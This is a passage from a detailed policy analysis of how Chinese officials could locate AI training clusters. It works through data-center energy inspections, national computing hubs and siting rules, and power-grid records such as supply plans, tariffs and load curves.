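Suppose an operator reports 80 million kilowatt-hours of IT electricity for a year. Dividing by 8,760 hours gives an average IT load of 9.13 megawatts. The estimated number of chips depends on each chip's power draw and how heavily the chips were used. The middle column of the table below uses the 1.5 kilowatts assumed for the Ascend 910C. All figures in the table are calculated as if the site held only AI systems.

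| Average draw, as a share of full power | 1 kW per chip | 1.5 kW per chip | 2 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,100 | 6,100 | 4,600 |
| 80% | 11,400 | 7,600 | 5,700 |
| 50% | 18,300 | 12,200 | 9,100 |

Other entries on MIIT's forms narrow that wide range. Operators must state the combined design power of their installed cabinets. If that is 14 megawatts, the cabinets can supply no more than about 9,300 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. The monthly readings give a lower limit. If the IT load averaged 10 megawatts in the busiest month, the site needed at least 6,700 such chips to draw that much. An official who knew the chip type would therefore estimate that the site had between 6,700 and 9,300 chips.

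The forms also have fields for the total number of IT units and the share of each type, such as ordinary CPU servers and the GPU servers that hold AI chips, which allow a more direct count. If this operator reports 2,000 units, 40 percent of them GPU servers with eight chips each, the site has 6,400 AI chips. At full power, the chips would draw 9.6 megawatts and the 1,200 ordinary servers, at half a kilowatt each, would draw 0.6. The average load of 9.13 megawatts fits well with that total of 10.2. The chip count is slightly below the earlier range because the range assigned all the power to AI chips.

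The IT meter is most useful when an operator understates its AI hardware. If the same company claimed that only 5 percent of its 2,000 units were GPU servers, the declared equipment could draw little more than 2 megawatts, but the meter would show more than four times that. The company could attribute the difference to ordinary servers, but it would have to declare about 16,000 of them, and an inspector on site might notice that they were missing.

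Hiding the electricity itself is also risky for the operator. Suppose the site's total is 100 million kilowatt-hours, so its true PUE is 1.25, and inspectors can check that total against the power bills. Every kilowatt-hour of IT use that the company reports as overhead raises its reported PUE. It could shift about 13 million, enough to hide about 1,000 chips, before its reported PUE passed 1.5. Operators worried about the efficiency limit may instead overstate their IT load. Under the 2024 plan, officials are to punish companies that invent energy savings, so its drafters evidently expected some to try. The drafters also asked for a study of higher electricity prices for inefficient sites, which would give operators more reason to report a low PUE.

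This method also has practical weaknesses. The share of GPU servers is based on the number of units, so a site where only a tenth of the servers hold AI chips may still use most of its power for AI. It is also unclear what counts as a unit. If an operator entered Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as one unit, its 384 chips would count the same as a server with eight.

### Why the PUE alone says nothing about chips

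Two sites with the same PUE can hold different machines. The site above has a PUE of 1.25 whether its 9.13 megawatts of IT load comes from 6,100 Huawei chips at full power or from 18,000 web servers. A site one tenth the size could also have the same PUE, because PUE is a ratio. A published list of PUE values without the underlying electricity figures would therefore be almost useless for finding training clusters.

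A very low PUE is weak evidence of AI hardware. Dense AI racks often need liquid cooling, which uses less power than chilling the air, but a cold climate also lowers the PUE of a site full of ordinary storage servers. PUE can also rise when a site uses less electricity. If the operator in the example installed more efficient servers that used 60 million kilowatt-hours instead of 80 million, and the overhead stayed at 20 million, the PUE would rise from 1.25 to 1.33.

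### MIIT's inspection, step by step

Inspectors cover all large and ultra-large data centers, plus smaller ones on local governments' lists of major energy users. The manual suggests a floor of 10 million kilowatt-hours a year for the smaller sites, which is an average load of 1.14 megawatts including overhead, or about 570 of the Huawei chips at a PUE of 1.34. The second 2021 plan requires officials to list data centers that use more than 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, an average load of 9.3 megawatts. Coverage of smaller sites between these two levels depends on local practice. A cluster of 10,000 Huawei chips counts as 6,000 standard racks, so its data center is large and is covered whether or not it is listed.

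The company first inspects its own site and sends a report to the local industry department. A company with several data centers must write a separate report for each. The report covers the meters, electricity figures, floor plan, cooling method, and the substations that supply the building. The company must also state whether it rents out cabinets, uses the site itself, or sells computing services, and what the computing is mainly used for. The manual's suggested answers for main use list AI training and AI inference (running finished models) separately.

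An energy inspection agency, working for the local department, then reviews the report. Its staff check that the entries are complete and consistent and that the company calculated its PUE correctly. They send faulty reports back for correction.

Inspectors then visit the site, where they examine the meters and their calibration certificates, compare the reported electricity with ledgers and bills, recalculate the PUE, and review how the company manages its energy use. They copy or photograph important records, and both the inspectors and the company's manager sign the findings. None of these steps requires inspectors to identify the servers or find out which jobs are running. They therefore rely mainly on the company's word for the GPU share and the stated use, and a company that trains models could write "mixed" as its use and still pass.

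After the visit, the agency writes a report on each site, and a company that wastes energy receives written recommendations. The 2026 program is tougher because local departments must publish the names of violators and revisit companies that broke the rules in 2025.

The provinces send their results to MIIT in a table with one row per data center. Each row gives the company, business model, stated use, number and types of IT units, total electricity and PUE. MIIT can divide the electricity by the PUE to get the IT load. If the provinces fill in the table as instructed, the ministry has something close to a registry of the country's large sites. It has two important gaps, because the forms have no field for tenants' names and none explicitly for the AI chip model. The form for major energy-using equipment does have a field for model numbers, but the manual doesn't make clear whether servers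 should be listed there.

The information also arrives late. The forms cover January to December, so a site that opened in February 2025 would have its first full year of data in 2026. If reports are due in September, as they were in Shanghai in 2026, officials would receive that data in September 2027, more than two and a half years after the site opened.

### Shanghai and Beijing

In a 2026 notice, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (上海市经济信息化委) listed 17 computing sites for the fuller inspection and told them to inspect themselves using MIIT's manuals. It also listed 94 facilities with more than 800 standard racks, whose operators fill in an energy report on the city's online platform. Both groups had about a month, until 11 September. The commission then uses the reports to choose which sites to visit, so many operators may never be inspected in person.

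Most entries on the two lists are single buildings or construction phases. China Telecom's Shanghai branch accounts for 16 of the 94. Tencent's AI computing center has buildings D7 and D8 on the shorter list and D5 and D6 on the longer one, and Alibaba's site in Fengjing is divided in the same way. An official estimating a cluster's size would have to add buildings together, because one cluster can extend across several.

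The IT load of an 800-rack site is also somewhat uncertain. It is 2 megawatts at the national value of 2.5 kilowatts per standard rack, but 上海市经济信息化委 (2021) counted a standard rack as 6 kilowatts when it invited proposals for new data centers. That definition would raise the threshold to 4.8 megawatts, or from about 1,300 Huawei chips to 3,200. The national value is more likely here, since the inspections follow MIIT's program and its manual uses 2.5. Either threshold is low enough to include any single building with 10,000 of these chips.

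Beijing's published checks instead cover whether projects went through the energy-conservation review and kept to it. In the last quarter of 2025, the Beijing Development and Reform Commission (北京市发展改革委) checked 32 randomly chosen projects of all kinds. Judging by their names, at least a dozen were computing centers. Officials did all 32 checks online, ten of them on 2 December, and found one violation, at a vaccine research center. Online checks can catch a missing approval or an inconsistent document, but officials would have to enter the building to tell whether the servers match the file.

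## National computing hubs and where data centers are actually built

The central government also tries to steer large data centers toward eight regions, the national computing hubs, through a program named East Data West Computing (东数西算). If nearly all large AI sites were in the hubs, an official looking for training clusters could ignore the rest of the country. How much that narrows the search depends on how big the hubs are and whether companies need permission to build elsewhere.

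### Eight hubs and ten zones

The NDRC announced the hubs in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou in December 2021 and the other four in early 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics. Each hub has one or two data center zones, where the government most wants large sites.

| Computing hub | Data center zones | Where the zones are |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Hebei, northwest of Beijing |
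| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu; the Yangtze River Delta demonstration zone | Anhui; the area where Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang meet |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Northern Guangdong |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | Around the two cities |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Next to Hohhot, the regional capital |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Next to Guiyang, the provincial capital |
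| Gansu | Qingyang | The Loess Plateau in the east of the province |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | The edge of the Tengger Desert |

The government's original hub plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* (2021), gave mainly economic reasons for the hubs. Demand for computing was rising fast, and the government wanted supply to keep up without overbuilding.

When the full program started in 2022, officials also stressed energy and the gap between rich and poor regions. At the end of 2021, nearly 80 percent of China's 4.15 million racks were in the eastern provinces, where land and power were scarce, according to Sixth Tone's *Five Things to Know About China’s Mega East-West Data Center Plan* (2022). The west had most of the renewable energy. Work that could tolerate a delay was to go west, while services that need a quick response, such as video streaming and online shopping, would stay near their users.

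The program's name is somewhat misleading, because three of the hubs surround the richest cities in the east. Liu Liehong, the head of the NDA, counted five of the eight as western at a government press conference in August 2025, but one of those five is Chengdu-Chongqing, whose two main cities have more than 50 million people combined. Irene and Nick pointed out in *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026, that only the four hubs of the first group are remote. A signal from the Zhangjiakou zone reaches Beijing in under two milliseconds, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (2026), so a site there can serve the capital almost as well as one in the suburbs.

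### Which siting rules bind

The 2024 national plan for greener data centers calls for stronger "rigid constraints" on siting, but most of the rules that follow are less strict. For comparison, the last row of the table shows an efficiency rule from the same plan that is worded to bind developers.

| Rule | Key words | Force |
|---|---|---|
| New large and ultra-large data centers go inside the ten zones | "should preferentially" (应优先) | Guidance; a developer may build elsewhere |
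| Cities whose data centers are under half full plan no more large ones | "in principle" (原则上) | A presumption that allows exceptions |
| Hub regions receive at least 60 percent of new computing power by the end of 2025 | a target with a date | A goal for governments, with no duty for any one company |
| Data center projects in the hubs keep their PUE at 1.2 or below | "must not" (不得) | A limit on each project |

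The rule for half-empty cities applies where data centers have operated for more than a year and equipment fills less than half of the racks across the city. Such a city should in principle plan no new data center zones and no new large or ultra-large sites. Neither this rule nor the preference for the zones applies to smaller sites. A building just under the 3,000-rack threshold for large sites could hold almost 5,000 of the Huawei chips used in the earlier examples.

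The plan sets no penalty for building outside a zone. Energy inspectors check whether a project passed its energy-conservation review and complied with the result, but the plan doesn't require them to check the location. Location matters mostly because it affects other decisions, such as how quickly a project is reviewed. AI computing centers in the national AI program get a faster review only if they fit the siting plan, and a provincial office that dislikes a location can slow the review.

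When the hubs were announced, the NDRC also told local governments "in principle" not to offer incentives for data centers elsewhere, Data Center Dynamics reported. But Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province outside all eight hubs, still subsidizes both computing and the electricity for it, according to 张 and 徐 (2026). It also has a 2 billion yuan fund that gives priority to power and computing infrastructure.

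Some cities are stricter than the national plan. Beijing's municipal government capped the city's total data center capacity in its *北京市数据中心统筹发展实施方案（2021-2023年）* and set out to close outdated sites, merge scattered ones and plan new capacity jointly with Tianjin and Hebei. It still allowed AI computing centers inside the city.

Foreign investors do face a binding rule on location. They may fully own a data center only in Beijing, Shenzhen, Hainan and the Lingang area of Shanghai, and elsewhere they need a Chinese majority partner, according to Dai's *How to Pick Your Hub*, a consultant's guide for such investors. Each project must also pass a security review that covers who controls the company. The government therefore has a much better record of who owns these few foreign-funded projects than the hub program could give it.

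### The 60 percent target

No official full-year total for 2025 appears to be public, but the hubs almost certainly reached the target. Liu said in August 2025 that the hubs accounted for more than 60 percent of new capacity, according to China Daily (2025).

A later figure allows a rough check of the target. By the end of July 2026, the hubs and three newer areas held more than 85 percent of China's 2,450 EFLOPS of AI computing, according to the NDA figures in 每日经济新闻's *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (2026). Two of the newer areas, Xinjiang and Qinghai, probably account for 3 or 4 percentage points at most. If the third, Heilongjiang, is also small, the hubs held about 80 percent, or 1,960 EFLOPS. The national total in Liu's speech eleven months earlier was 780 EFLOPS. Even if the hubs had held all of that, they would still have added 1,180 of the 1,670 EFLOPS China gained since, or 71 percent.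 The check is limited because the target was for all types of computing, not just AI, and these eleven months include only the last months of 2025.

The target was also easy to meet. The 2024 plan doesn't define a "hub region", and official statistics tend to count whole provinces, so the eight hubs cover 14 of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions, including Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Jiangsu. About 72.6 percent of all racks were in hub provinces in mid-2025, according to Dai's figures from CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy. A developer could build in Suzhou or Guangzhou rather than Ningxia and still help to meet the target.

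Dai also writes that more than 70 percent of new capacity has gone to the west, which is hard to believe unless the figure includes the eastern hubs.

### What changed in 2026

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues the program and adds a national network to link computing sites of different sizes, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). Planners now also treat computing and electricity together, which is a larger change for siting. *AI缺电有了新解法！这家产业园刚获批竟吸引百亿元投资* (张, 2026) reports that four central agencies called in May 2026 for computing facilities to gather in areas rich in renewable energy. The NEA plans to coordinate construction of the new power grid and the computing network, according to 人民日报海外版's *全国已批复算力设施绿电直连项目12个* (2026). None of these announcements sets a new percentage for the hubs.

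Official planning now extends beyond the eight national hubs. An energy storage plan issued by the NDRC and the NEA in November 2026 lists the hubs together with "computing-power coordination areas" in Qinghai, Xinjiang and Heilongjiang, according to the news site TMTPost. Xinjiang gets the same policy treatment as a hub, the regional newspaper Xinjiang Daily reported in June. The regional government wants 60,000 PFLOPS of computing power by the end of the year, and one China Unicom project in Changji accounts for 16,000 of that.

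Qinghai's new park in Hainan prefecture, which is unrelated to Hainan island, won approval in April. Seven of its 17 registered projects are data centers that are running or under construction. Local officials expect all 17 projects to use about a billion kilowatt-hours a year once complete, 张 reported, which is an average load of 114 megawatts. At the officials' PUE of 1.1 for the area, that would be enough to run about 69,000 of the Huawei chips at full power. One company there told 张 that its main business is training large models, so the park is a plausible place to look for training clusters even though it is outside the eight hubs.

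### The plan and the map

Irene and Nick argue that the program has mostly moved data centers to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. Their main evidence is CAICT's 2025 ranking of provinces by data center capacity:

1. Hebei
2. Guangdong
3. Jiangsu
4. Guizhou
5. Inner Mongolia
6. Shanghai
7. Zhejiang
8. Beijing
9. Shanxi
10. Shandong

Eight of the ten provinces, all but Shanxi and Shandong, are in a hub, but only Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are in the four remote hubs. Most capacity can therefore be in the hubs, as the government reports, and also near eastern cities, as ChinaTalk reports.

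The ranking is weaker evidence about AI chips, because it covers data centers in general and AI computing has since grown very quickly in a few western places. Guizhou passed 150 EFLOPS in 2025, nearly three times its 2024 figure, and AI made up more than 90 percent of it, according to China Daily (2026). Hohhot had more than 125 EFLOPS, 96 percent of it AI, according to 廉 (2026). By these figures, Hohhot alone has almost twice as much AI computing as all of Jiangsu, which ranks third on CAICT's list. Guizhou and Hohhot together have about 255 EFLOPS of AI computing, or 16 percent of the national total at the end of 2025. Local governments have a reason to report high numbers and may count differently, but the gap is too wide for these factors to explain all of it.

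廉 also reports that Hohhot has several working 10,000-chip-class clusters, including ones for Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, and for the computing company Paratera. The city hopes to have 400 EFLOPS by the end of 2026. In Zhongwei, six of China's ten largest computing companies had moved into the main data center park by the end of April 2026, according to 环球网.

The west seems to have a few very large AI sites and many other centers that have little to do with AI. Xinhua's *算电协同（上）* (2026) describes a site in Yiwu, a small town in the Xinjiang desert, that provides 2,000 PFLOPS for training the self-driving model of Changan, a carmaker in Chongqing about 2,000 kilometers away. Training suits remote places because a delay of some milliseconds between the customer and the site doesn't affect it. Irene and Nick describe the western sites as a handful of centers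 that run finished models for a thinly populated region, which doesn't fit such cases well. But as they note, a trade newspaper under the industry ministry found in March 2026 that some western hubs still consisted mainly of ordinary computing.

### Half-empty centers

The west had idle data centers before the program began. In 2021, western facilities used 30 to 40 percent of their capacity, compared with about two thirds in the east, according to Sixth Tone. Reports of overbuilding continued after AI became the main reason to build. Irene and Nick cite a state newspaper's account of an AI computing center that a western city built more than 20 kilometers outside town. Equipment filled less than half of its racks, and the installed servers were in use less than 30 percent of the time. If both figures are right, less than 15 percent of the planned capacity was in use. Running the center cost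 more than 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) a year.

The same newspaper counted nearly 150 AI computing centers in operation in late 2024 and almost 400 more planned or under construction. The one center it described may well be an unusually bad case, but the rating agency Dagong Credit also found in June 2026 that some computing capacity had long stood idle despite temporary shortages. A July 2026 feature in a Guiyang newspaper partly blamed regions for building their own facilities to different standards, which left the facilities isolated from one another. A company executive told the paper that the national supercomputing network had used less than half of its resources before it began sharing work between centers.

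Local governments had several reasons to build anyway. Some required companies to build a data center locally before bidding for "smart city" contracts, even where using one elsewhere would have been cheaper and safer, according to an expert at a state research center cited in Sixth Tone's article. Places with a lot of wind and sun wanted a buyer for their electricity. Hainan prefecture generated 47.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and used only 1.7 billion, according to 张. Hohhot hopes that computing will also bring factories, and 45 makers of computing and power equipment have set up there. The city spends 128 million yuan a year supporting the industry, including 50 million for vouchers that help customers pay for computing.

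Cheap power was also a weaker reason to build data centers in the west than it seemed. The NDRC argued that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, but those costs exclude the building and the chips. A ChinaTalk estimate that Irene and Nick quote puts electricity at only about 5 percent of the full three-year cost of a 400-megawatt AI site.

Dai puts industrial power prices at 0.6 to 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the eastern hubs and 0.28 to 0.40 in the western ones. A cluster of 10,000 Huawei chips uses about 176 million kilowatt-hours a year at full power, so moving it west would save about 63 million yuan ($9 million) a year. That saving is worthwhile but small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars the servers cost, and a few weeks of idle chips could cancel it out.

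Idle centers create false leads for a registry. A large building in Ningxia with a big grid connection and an approved energy report may contain very few chips. Plans are even less reliable. Only 13.6 percent of the AI computing projects that attracted investment in the first nine months of 2026 were operating, while 71.6 percent were still in planning or preparation, according to *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* (Wu, 2026).

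### What location adds to a registry

Nationally, the hubs narrow a search less than one might expect from the 85 percent figure. The hub provinces and the three newer areas make up 17 of 31 provincial-level regions. The remaining 15 percent of 2,450 EFLOPS is also too large to ignore. It comes to 367 EFLOPS, equal to about 46 clusters of 10,000 Huawei chips each, which is almost as many large sites as the whole country had in mid-2026. Much of it is surely in small centers, such as the one Wu mentions in Guangnan county, Yunnan. But Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan, has tens of thousands of Chinese-made AI chips at a core site of the national supercomputing network, according to the Guiyang newspaper. Henan is in no hub or coordination area, so an official who searched only those areas would miss one of the largest sites in the country.

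Location helps more within a thinly populated province, where a few sites can hold nearly all the computing power. One China Unicom park has over 70 percent of Qinghai's computing power, according to Xinhua's *绿电赋能国产算力* (2026). Its more than 10,000 AI chips come from seven Chinese brands. Chips of different makes are hard to link for one training run, so the park probably holds several smaller clusters. An official would need the chip records to confirm this.

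Hub totals can also include machines located elsewhere. The Chongqing government's June 2026 plan supports clusters of 10,000 chips at a joint base in Xinjiang and sets a goal of 100,000 PFLOPS of AI computing that the city can dispatch by 2027. If Chongqing counts the Xinjiang chips toward that goal and Xinjiang counts them toward its own, the same chips would be counted twice. A registry would have to record the machines' address separately from the government that claims them.

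A hub is a region on a planning map, and any data center located there belongs to it without having to apply. The program therefore creates no license that an official could revoke and no complete list of sites. Local governments come closer to providing such a list. In 2023, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission had experts assess proposed data centers against the city's building guidelines and published the projects that passed. 上海市经济信息化委 (2023) gives each project's developer, address, number of racks and total design power. Several entries are for 3,000 racks and 18 megawatts, enough for about 12,000 of the Huawei chips. Shanghai counted 6 kilowatts per rack, so each of those sites equals 7,200 racks in the national unit. Anyone merging the city's list with others would need to use megawatts rather than rack counts.

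## What the power grid records about a data center

A full data center draws much more power than a half-empty one with the same approved plans. The grid company measures that draw from the day it connects the site. It opens a file on the customer well before then, because a large site must declare how much power it needs and what for before it can get a connection.

Three state-owned companies hold nearly all of these files: State Grid, China Southern Power Grid and Inner Mongolia Power, which supplies western Inner Mongolia, including Hohhot and the Horinger data center zone. The NDRC's *Power Supply Business Rules* (供电营业规则, 2024) apply to all three.

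### From the application to the supply plan

To get a grid connection, the developer of the 10,000-chip site in the earlier examples must submit proof of identity, proof of its rights to the property, the government's approval of the project, and a list of its electrical equipment. Under State Grid's 2019 connection rules, staff can open the file with proof of identity alone and collect the rest when they visit the site. During that visit, they check how much power the customer needs, what it is for and how the load will behave.

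The grid company then writes a supply plan, which lists the account name, address, capacity, industry, load characteristics, connection points, voltage and meter locations. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical guidelines for power supply schemes of users connected to power grid* (2023), a recommended national standard, includes a template for high-voltage customers, so files from different grid companies should be similar enough to merge.

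The company has 10 working days to send the plan to a high-voltage customer with one source of supply, or 20 days for a customer with two. Guangdong Power Grid, part of China Southern, allows 22 or 32 working days for all its own steps. Building the connection can take far longer. In Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say*, Wang Zesen, of a State Grid research institute in northern Hebei, said that connecting to a substation of 220 kilovolts (kV) or above takes at least three to five years.

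Officials could therefore learn about the largest sites years before any chips arrive, but some of those sites will never open. A high-voltage supply plan lapses after a year if the customer hasn't started building its part of the connection. The company can extend the plan by at most one more year.

### Voltage as a guide to size

Grid companies supply larger customers at higher voltages, so the voltage alone roughly indicates a site's size. It also determines which office handles the connection. The table shows typical practice, which varies between cities, and how State Grid divides this work among its offices outside the four cities that rank as provinces.

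| Site load | Huawei chips at full power | Typical supply voltage | State Grid office in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 500 | 10 kV | County company, or the city company in urban areas |
| 10 MW | 5,000 | 35 kV, or several 10 kV lines where there is no 35 kV network | County company, or the city company in urban areas |
| 100 MW | 50,000 | 110 or 220 kV | City company at 110 kV; provincial company leads the technical reviews at 220 kV |

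The capacity a data center applies for is usually much higher than its load. Data centers commonly install two sets of supply equipment, each able to carry the whole site. Dagong Credit found that developers also apply for enough power to run every cabinet at its peak, although customers fill the cabinets gradually and rarely use the servers fully.

The 10,000-chip site draws about 20 megawatts. Large customers must get at least 0.9 megawatts of useful power from each megavolt-ampere (MVA, the unit for transformer capacity) they draw at peak times. With two sets of equipment that can each supply 20 megawatts, the site might apply for about 45 MVA. That generally means a 110 kV connection. An official who treated all of that capacity as load would estimate 20,000 chips, twice the real number.

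### The design file and the customer's own substation

High-voltage customers must also give the grid company the design of their electrical installation. It includes a map of where the load is, a breakdown of the load by type, the main electrical equipment, backup power and wiring diagrams, as well as how much electricity the main production equipment uses and how long the supply may be interrupted. For a data center, this information could show which halls use the most power, and a long permitted interruption might suggest work that can wait, such as training. However, the rules were written for all kinds of customers and don't require them to report chip models.

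The grid company's inspection before switching on the power adds little information about the servers. State Grid dropped most checks of customers' internal equipment to speed up connections, and its inspectors concentrate on equipment that could affect the public grid. They look at transformers, protection devices and meters, so they may never enter a server hall.

Some large sites build their own substations, which creates records outside the grid company as well. An environmental report from March 2026 describes a 220 kV substation for the expansion of a computing center in Datong, a city in Shanxi province outside the eight hubs. The report lists the substation's exact coordinates, three 150 MVA transformers and 72 outgoing 10 kV lines. If half of that capacity is a reserve, the substation could supply about 200 megawatts, enough for 100,000 of the Huawei chips. Eight local bodies, including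 the land office and the county's military office, commented on the power line's route.

The developer is Huoshanyun (Datong) Technology. Its name resembles that of ByteDance's Volcano Engine (火山引擎), but an official would need company records to confirm a link.

Not all public versions of these reports give the substation's coordinates. A July 2026 report on another data center's substation in Datong leaves them blank, while a 2025 filing in Chongqing includes them for a 110 kV substation at a China Unicom data center. Environmental officials presumably receive the complete versions.

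### Contracts, tariffs and hidden tenants

The supply contract builds on the application, the supply plan and the inspection report, and it also sets the customer's tariff. Data centers pay the general industrial and commercial tariff, so the tariff class doesn't distinguish them from factories or shopping malls. Each account also has an industry code, which the grid company can ask the customer to correct if it is wrong. The code is more useful than the tariff class for finding data centers, but it can miss server halls that belong to companies in other industries, as in the energy-conservation review.

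Replacing web servers with AI servers changes neither the site's tariff nor its industry category. If the site stays within its contracted capacity, the operator has no reason to contact the grid company. Unused capacity from the original application could therefore power thousands of additional chips.

Customers with 315 kilovolt-amperes or more of capacity pay a two-part tariff under the NDRC's 2023 notice on grid tariffs, which set prices for 2023 to 2025. One part covers the electricity used. The other depends on either the capacity of the customer's transformers or its maximum demand, the highest load in the month. In Beijing, a customer at 35 to 110 kV paid 30 yuan a month per kilovolt-ampere of capacity or 48 yuan per kilowatt of maximum demand. With both sets of transformers in service, the 10,000-chip site would pay 1.35 million yuan a month for its 45 MVA of capacity, or about 960,000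 yuan for a maximum demand of 20 megawatts. Its operator would probably choose to pay by maximum demand, and each bill would then show the site's peak load for the month.

The tariff also gives operators a reason to report idle centers. A customer can ask the grid company to seal an unused transformer for 15 days to two years, and does not pay for its capacity during that time. An official could use these requests to remove half-empty buildings from a list of possible training sites.

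Tenants are much harder to find. A company that rents out server halls can apply for one connection for the whole property and distribute the power through its own cables. Any tenant meters belong to the landlord, and the grid company doesn't use them for billing. A tenant can't simply open a separate account, because the rules allow a customer to split an account only if each part has its own property title.

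The opposite problem arises on a campus with several owners, where one training cluster could draw power through several accounts in different names.

### What the meter measures and who sees the readings

The grid company installs, seals and maintains the billing meter. It normally places the meter where its equipment ends and the customer's begins, which for supplies of 35 kV or more is usually just outside the customer's property or substation. At a site like the one in Datong, a meter at that boundary would measure the combined load of all 72 outgoing lines. The operator may measure each line separately, but those readings belong to the operator.

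The billing meter measures electricity used by cooling and other overhead as well as by IT equipment. Estimating the IT load from the meter reading requires the site's PUE, which the operator reports to MIIT.

The national rules require the grid company to read the meter on set dates and allow it to do so remotely. They don't set an interval for remote readings, but Chinese grid companies commonly collect data from large customers every 15 minutes. That gives 96 readings a day, compared with one figure a month on MIIT's inspection forms.

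Central agencies routinely receive much less detail:

- The NDRC receives yearly figures on load and contracted capacity by voltage level, which the grid companies must send by the end of May.
- The NEA and its regional offices supervise the supply companies and receive regular reports from them.
- MIIT gets the electricity use of individual data centers mainly from their operators, through its energy inspections.

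None of these duties gives an agency live readings from a single customer's meter, so an official would probably have to ask the grid company for them. The company should be able to answer quickly. China Southern already tracks its data centers separately, and a search for accounts above 10 megawatts with the right industry code would be simple. A nationwide request would be harder because it would involve three grid companies and an unknown number of data center accounts filed under other industry codes.

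### What a load curve can reveal

A load curve shows how a site's power draw changes over time. Training has a distinctive pattern because all the chips work on one job in step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a model on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. When the chips paused together to save their progress or wait for data from one another, the data center's power draw could change almost instantly by tens of megawatts.

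Inference is less synchronized than training because the chips serve many separate requests. Patel, Choukse and colleagues compared the two in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (2024), using data from a cloud provider's working clusters. The training clusters peaked at nearly all of their available power, and the inference clusters at about four fifths. Within two seconds, the training load could change by more than a third of the available power, while the inference load changed by less than a tenth.

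A billing meter would miss most of these swings. If the servers of the 10,000-chip cluster cut their 15-megawatt draw by a third for two seconds out of every 20, the average falls by only half a megawatt, and a curve of 15-minute readings looks flat. A curve that stays flat for days or weeks is a clue that the cluster is training a model, because ordinary web hosting and inference tend to follow their users' waking hours. If the chips are idle before and after a long run, the curve could also rise sharply when the run starts and fall sharply when it ends. But other steady work, including cryptocurrency mining, produces a similar curve.

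Grid companies have another source of data on the fast swings in power use. State Grid tells customers whose load could disturb the grid to commission a study of the effects, and it checks whether the design includes monitoring equipment and a way to limit the disturbance. Dagong Credit describes the power use of large training runs as a shock to local grids, so this rule could well cover a big training cluster. State Grid would then have a technical file on the swings, the feature that best separates training from other work.

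Fast swings in power use don't prove that a site is training a model. Wang Jun of NR Electric, a maker of grid equipment, told Yicai Global that inference loads can also change within milliseconds. Training and inference probably differ in the size of the swings across a whole site, but that size is hard to judge without measurements from similar sites.

The load factor, a site's average load divided by its peak, is easier to obtain but less informative. 环球网 reported in March 2026 that plans for the data centers in Zhongwei are based on 105 megawatts of existing load using 740 million kilowatt-hours a year, and 192 megawatts of new load using 1.55 billion. Those figures imply load factors of about 80 percent and 92 percent. They are planning assumptions, and the low national average suggests that real sites may run well below them.

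Several ordinary features of a data center blur the pattern further. Batteries and the site's own power electronics can absorb swings that last seconds, and larger batteries can change the load curve for hours. In a building with many tenants, a 20-megawatt training run may be a tenth of a 200-megawatt total, and the daily cycle in demand from the other tenants' customers hides it. Two data centers on the same public line are easier to separate because each has its own billing meter, but an official with data only from the substation would see only their combined load.

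### Load management and the 2026 coordination policy

When power is short, grid companies follow an "orderly power use" plan (有序用电) that sets out the cuts in advance. The authorities approve the plan, and the companies must announce it to customers. Before connecting a high-voltage customer, State Grid checks that the site has working equipment to report its electricity use and control its load. A business that tampers with this equipment pays only 5,000 yuan (about $730) each time, but customers who refuse to follow the plan can lose their supply.

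Under the newer policy of coordinating computing with electricity (算电协同), data centers are supposed to adapt before a shortage occurs. The policy first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2026. The five-year energy plan released in June was the first to include AI's power demand in national energy strategy, according to DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026). A July renewable energy plan then required developers to plan new data centers together with renewable power projects, as DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026) reported.

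Data centers have begun to offer the grid flexibility in how much power they draw. In August, 11 centers in northern Hebei, where data centers account for more than 10 percent of electricity use, together freed more than 100 megawatts. That averages about 9 megawatts per center, about the power that 4,500 of the Huawei chips use. In September, two centers in Wuhan made 15 megawatts of adjustable load available through a virtual power plant, a platform that combines many small sources of flexibility and sells them to the grid.

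A data center that takes part in demand response has to state how much load it can drop and for how long, which creates a new kind of record. Operators can delay training, offline image processing and backups, but not live services. A site that offers to cut most of its load at short notice is therefore more likely to have training or other deferrable work. This is weak evidence, because the operator might use batteries instead of pausing jobs.

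Grid companies can monitor the meters and substations, but they still don't know which jobs cause the load. Wang Zesen said that they can't see how the computing inside a facility is running. Grid companies, investors and regulators haven't agreed how to share that information. Dagong Credit found that dispatchers also lack current data on how much load each center could adjust and which tasks have priority, partly because different authorities manage computing and electricity. If the coordination policy closes this gap, grid companies could receive much of the information on use that the other records lack.

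However, the same policy will make load curves harder to interpret. Electricity prices in Shandong and Sichuan have fallen below zero on some afternoons with a lot of wind and solar power. If an operator moves training jobs into those hours, the data center's flat load curve will start to follow the price, and it may then resemble the curve of a site whose user traffic rises and falls each day.

### Direct renewable supply and on-site generation

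The grid company's readings are most likely to be incomplete when a data center gets power directly from a solar or wind farm. In Zhongwei, a subsidiary of the state power company Datang built a 500-megawatt solar farm about 5 kilometers from the data center park. Four private 110 kV lines and two switching stations connect the farm to data centers in the park. A China Mobile facility began receiving this power in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026), and more than 80 percent of its electricity is now green.

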